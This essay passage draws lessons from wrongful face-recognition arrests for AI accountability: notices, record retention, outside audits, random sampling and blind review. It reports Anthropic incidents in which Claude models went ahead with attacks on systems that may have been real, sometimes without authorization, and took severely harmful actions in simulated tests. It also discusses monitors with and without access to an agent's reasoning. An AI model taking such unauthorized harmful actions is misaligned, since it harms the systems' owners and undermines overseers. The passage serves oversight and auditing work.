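Once someone has found an AI failure, it can be much easier to investigate than a human one, because researchers can rerun the model with different evidence. Nobody can rerun the 2019 investigation of Robert Williams with one fact changed to see whether the detective still asks for a warrant. Anthropic restarted Claude models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence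 was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorized.

Anthropic could also estimate how often the failure occurs, while police have no comparable figure for wrongful arrests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so the rate in real systems could be quite different.

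### Measures that would have exposed the arrests sooner

Police in Miami rarely told people about the face search behind their arrest, and Michael Oliver learned of his only after his case was over. When software contributes to a decision against someone, that person should therefore be told early enough to contest the decision. For a job or a benefit, the notice should name the system and the main information it used, because saying only that "automated tools" were involved gives the person nothing to check. Chatbot users already know that they are using software, but outsiders who receive forms and messages from an AI agent may not. Agents could identify themselves in what they send and give an address for complaints, so that an official who receives a strange form knows whom to ask. These measures don't help people who can't tell that the output was wrong.

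Records have to last longer than errors usually take to surface. Detroit's one-year minimum is too short, because four of the 13 arrests with usable dates took more than a year to become public. All 13 became public within five years, so five years is a sensible minimum for decisions that can deprive people of their freedom or income. The record should include what the system received and which alternatives it ranked, because a candidate list can show how weak a match was. Keeping every private chat for five years would create a serious privacy risk, so companies could keep records of consequential actions for longer than ordinary conversations and let users save their own copies.

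Someone outside the organization that made the mistake also needs access to its records. Robert Williams's lawyers got access through a lawsuit. After its incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, read its transcripts and question employees, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations in the company, give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and have them report incidents. Such access could reveal failures that no victim knows about, but it is weaker than a court order because the company agrees to it and can presumably end it.

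Organizations that use AI should also check whether its decisions were right, which most official audits of face searches did not do. They could investigate a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody has complained about. If the 93 percent error rate in Michigan applied to all the state's fraud accusations, checking five at random would almost certainly have exposed the problem. An employer could similarly interview a few applicants whom the software had rejected.

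Small random samples usually miss rare failures. The three incidents Anthropic found first involved six test runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of those runs, and a 10 percent sample about a 47 percent chance. To find failures this rare and serious, a company needs software to scan every log and people to check what it flags. Sampling is better suited to common errors that each do a little damage, and it also lets the company estimate the error rate.

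Stewart and Kukucka advise face examiners to record their own judgment before they see the system's answer, and people who review other AI systems' answers could do the same. The security consultant who picked Robert Williams from a lineup had already heard that face recognition had produced a match. A recruiter could read an application before seeing its score, and a caseworker could decide whether a claim looks fraudulent before learning that the software flagged it. This takes longer than approving the system's answer, so an agency with many cases might do it only for a sample and for the decisions that would hurt people most.

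The same rule can apply when the reviewer is a model. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. A monitor that sees an agent's actions without its explanations might therefore catch an error that would seem reasonable with them. It would also lose useful information, since the monitors that read the reasoning did catch the other incidents. Companies could run both kinds and have a person examine the cases where they disagree.
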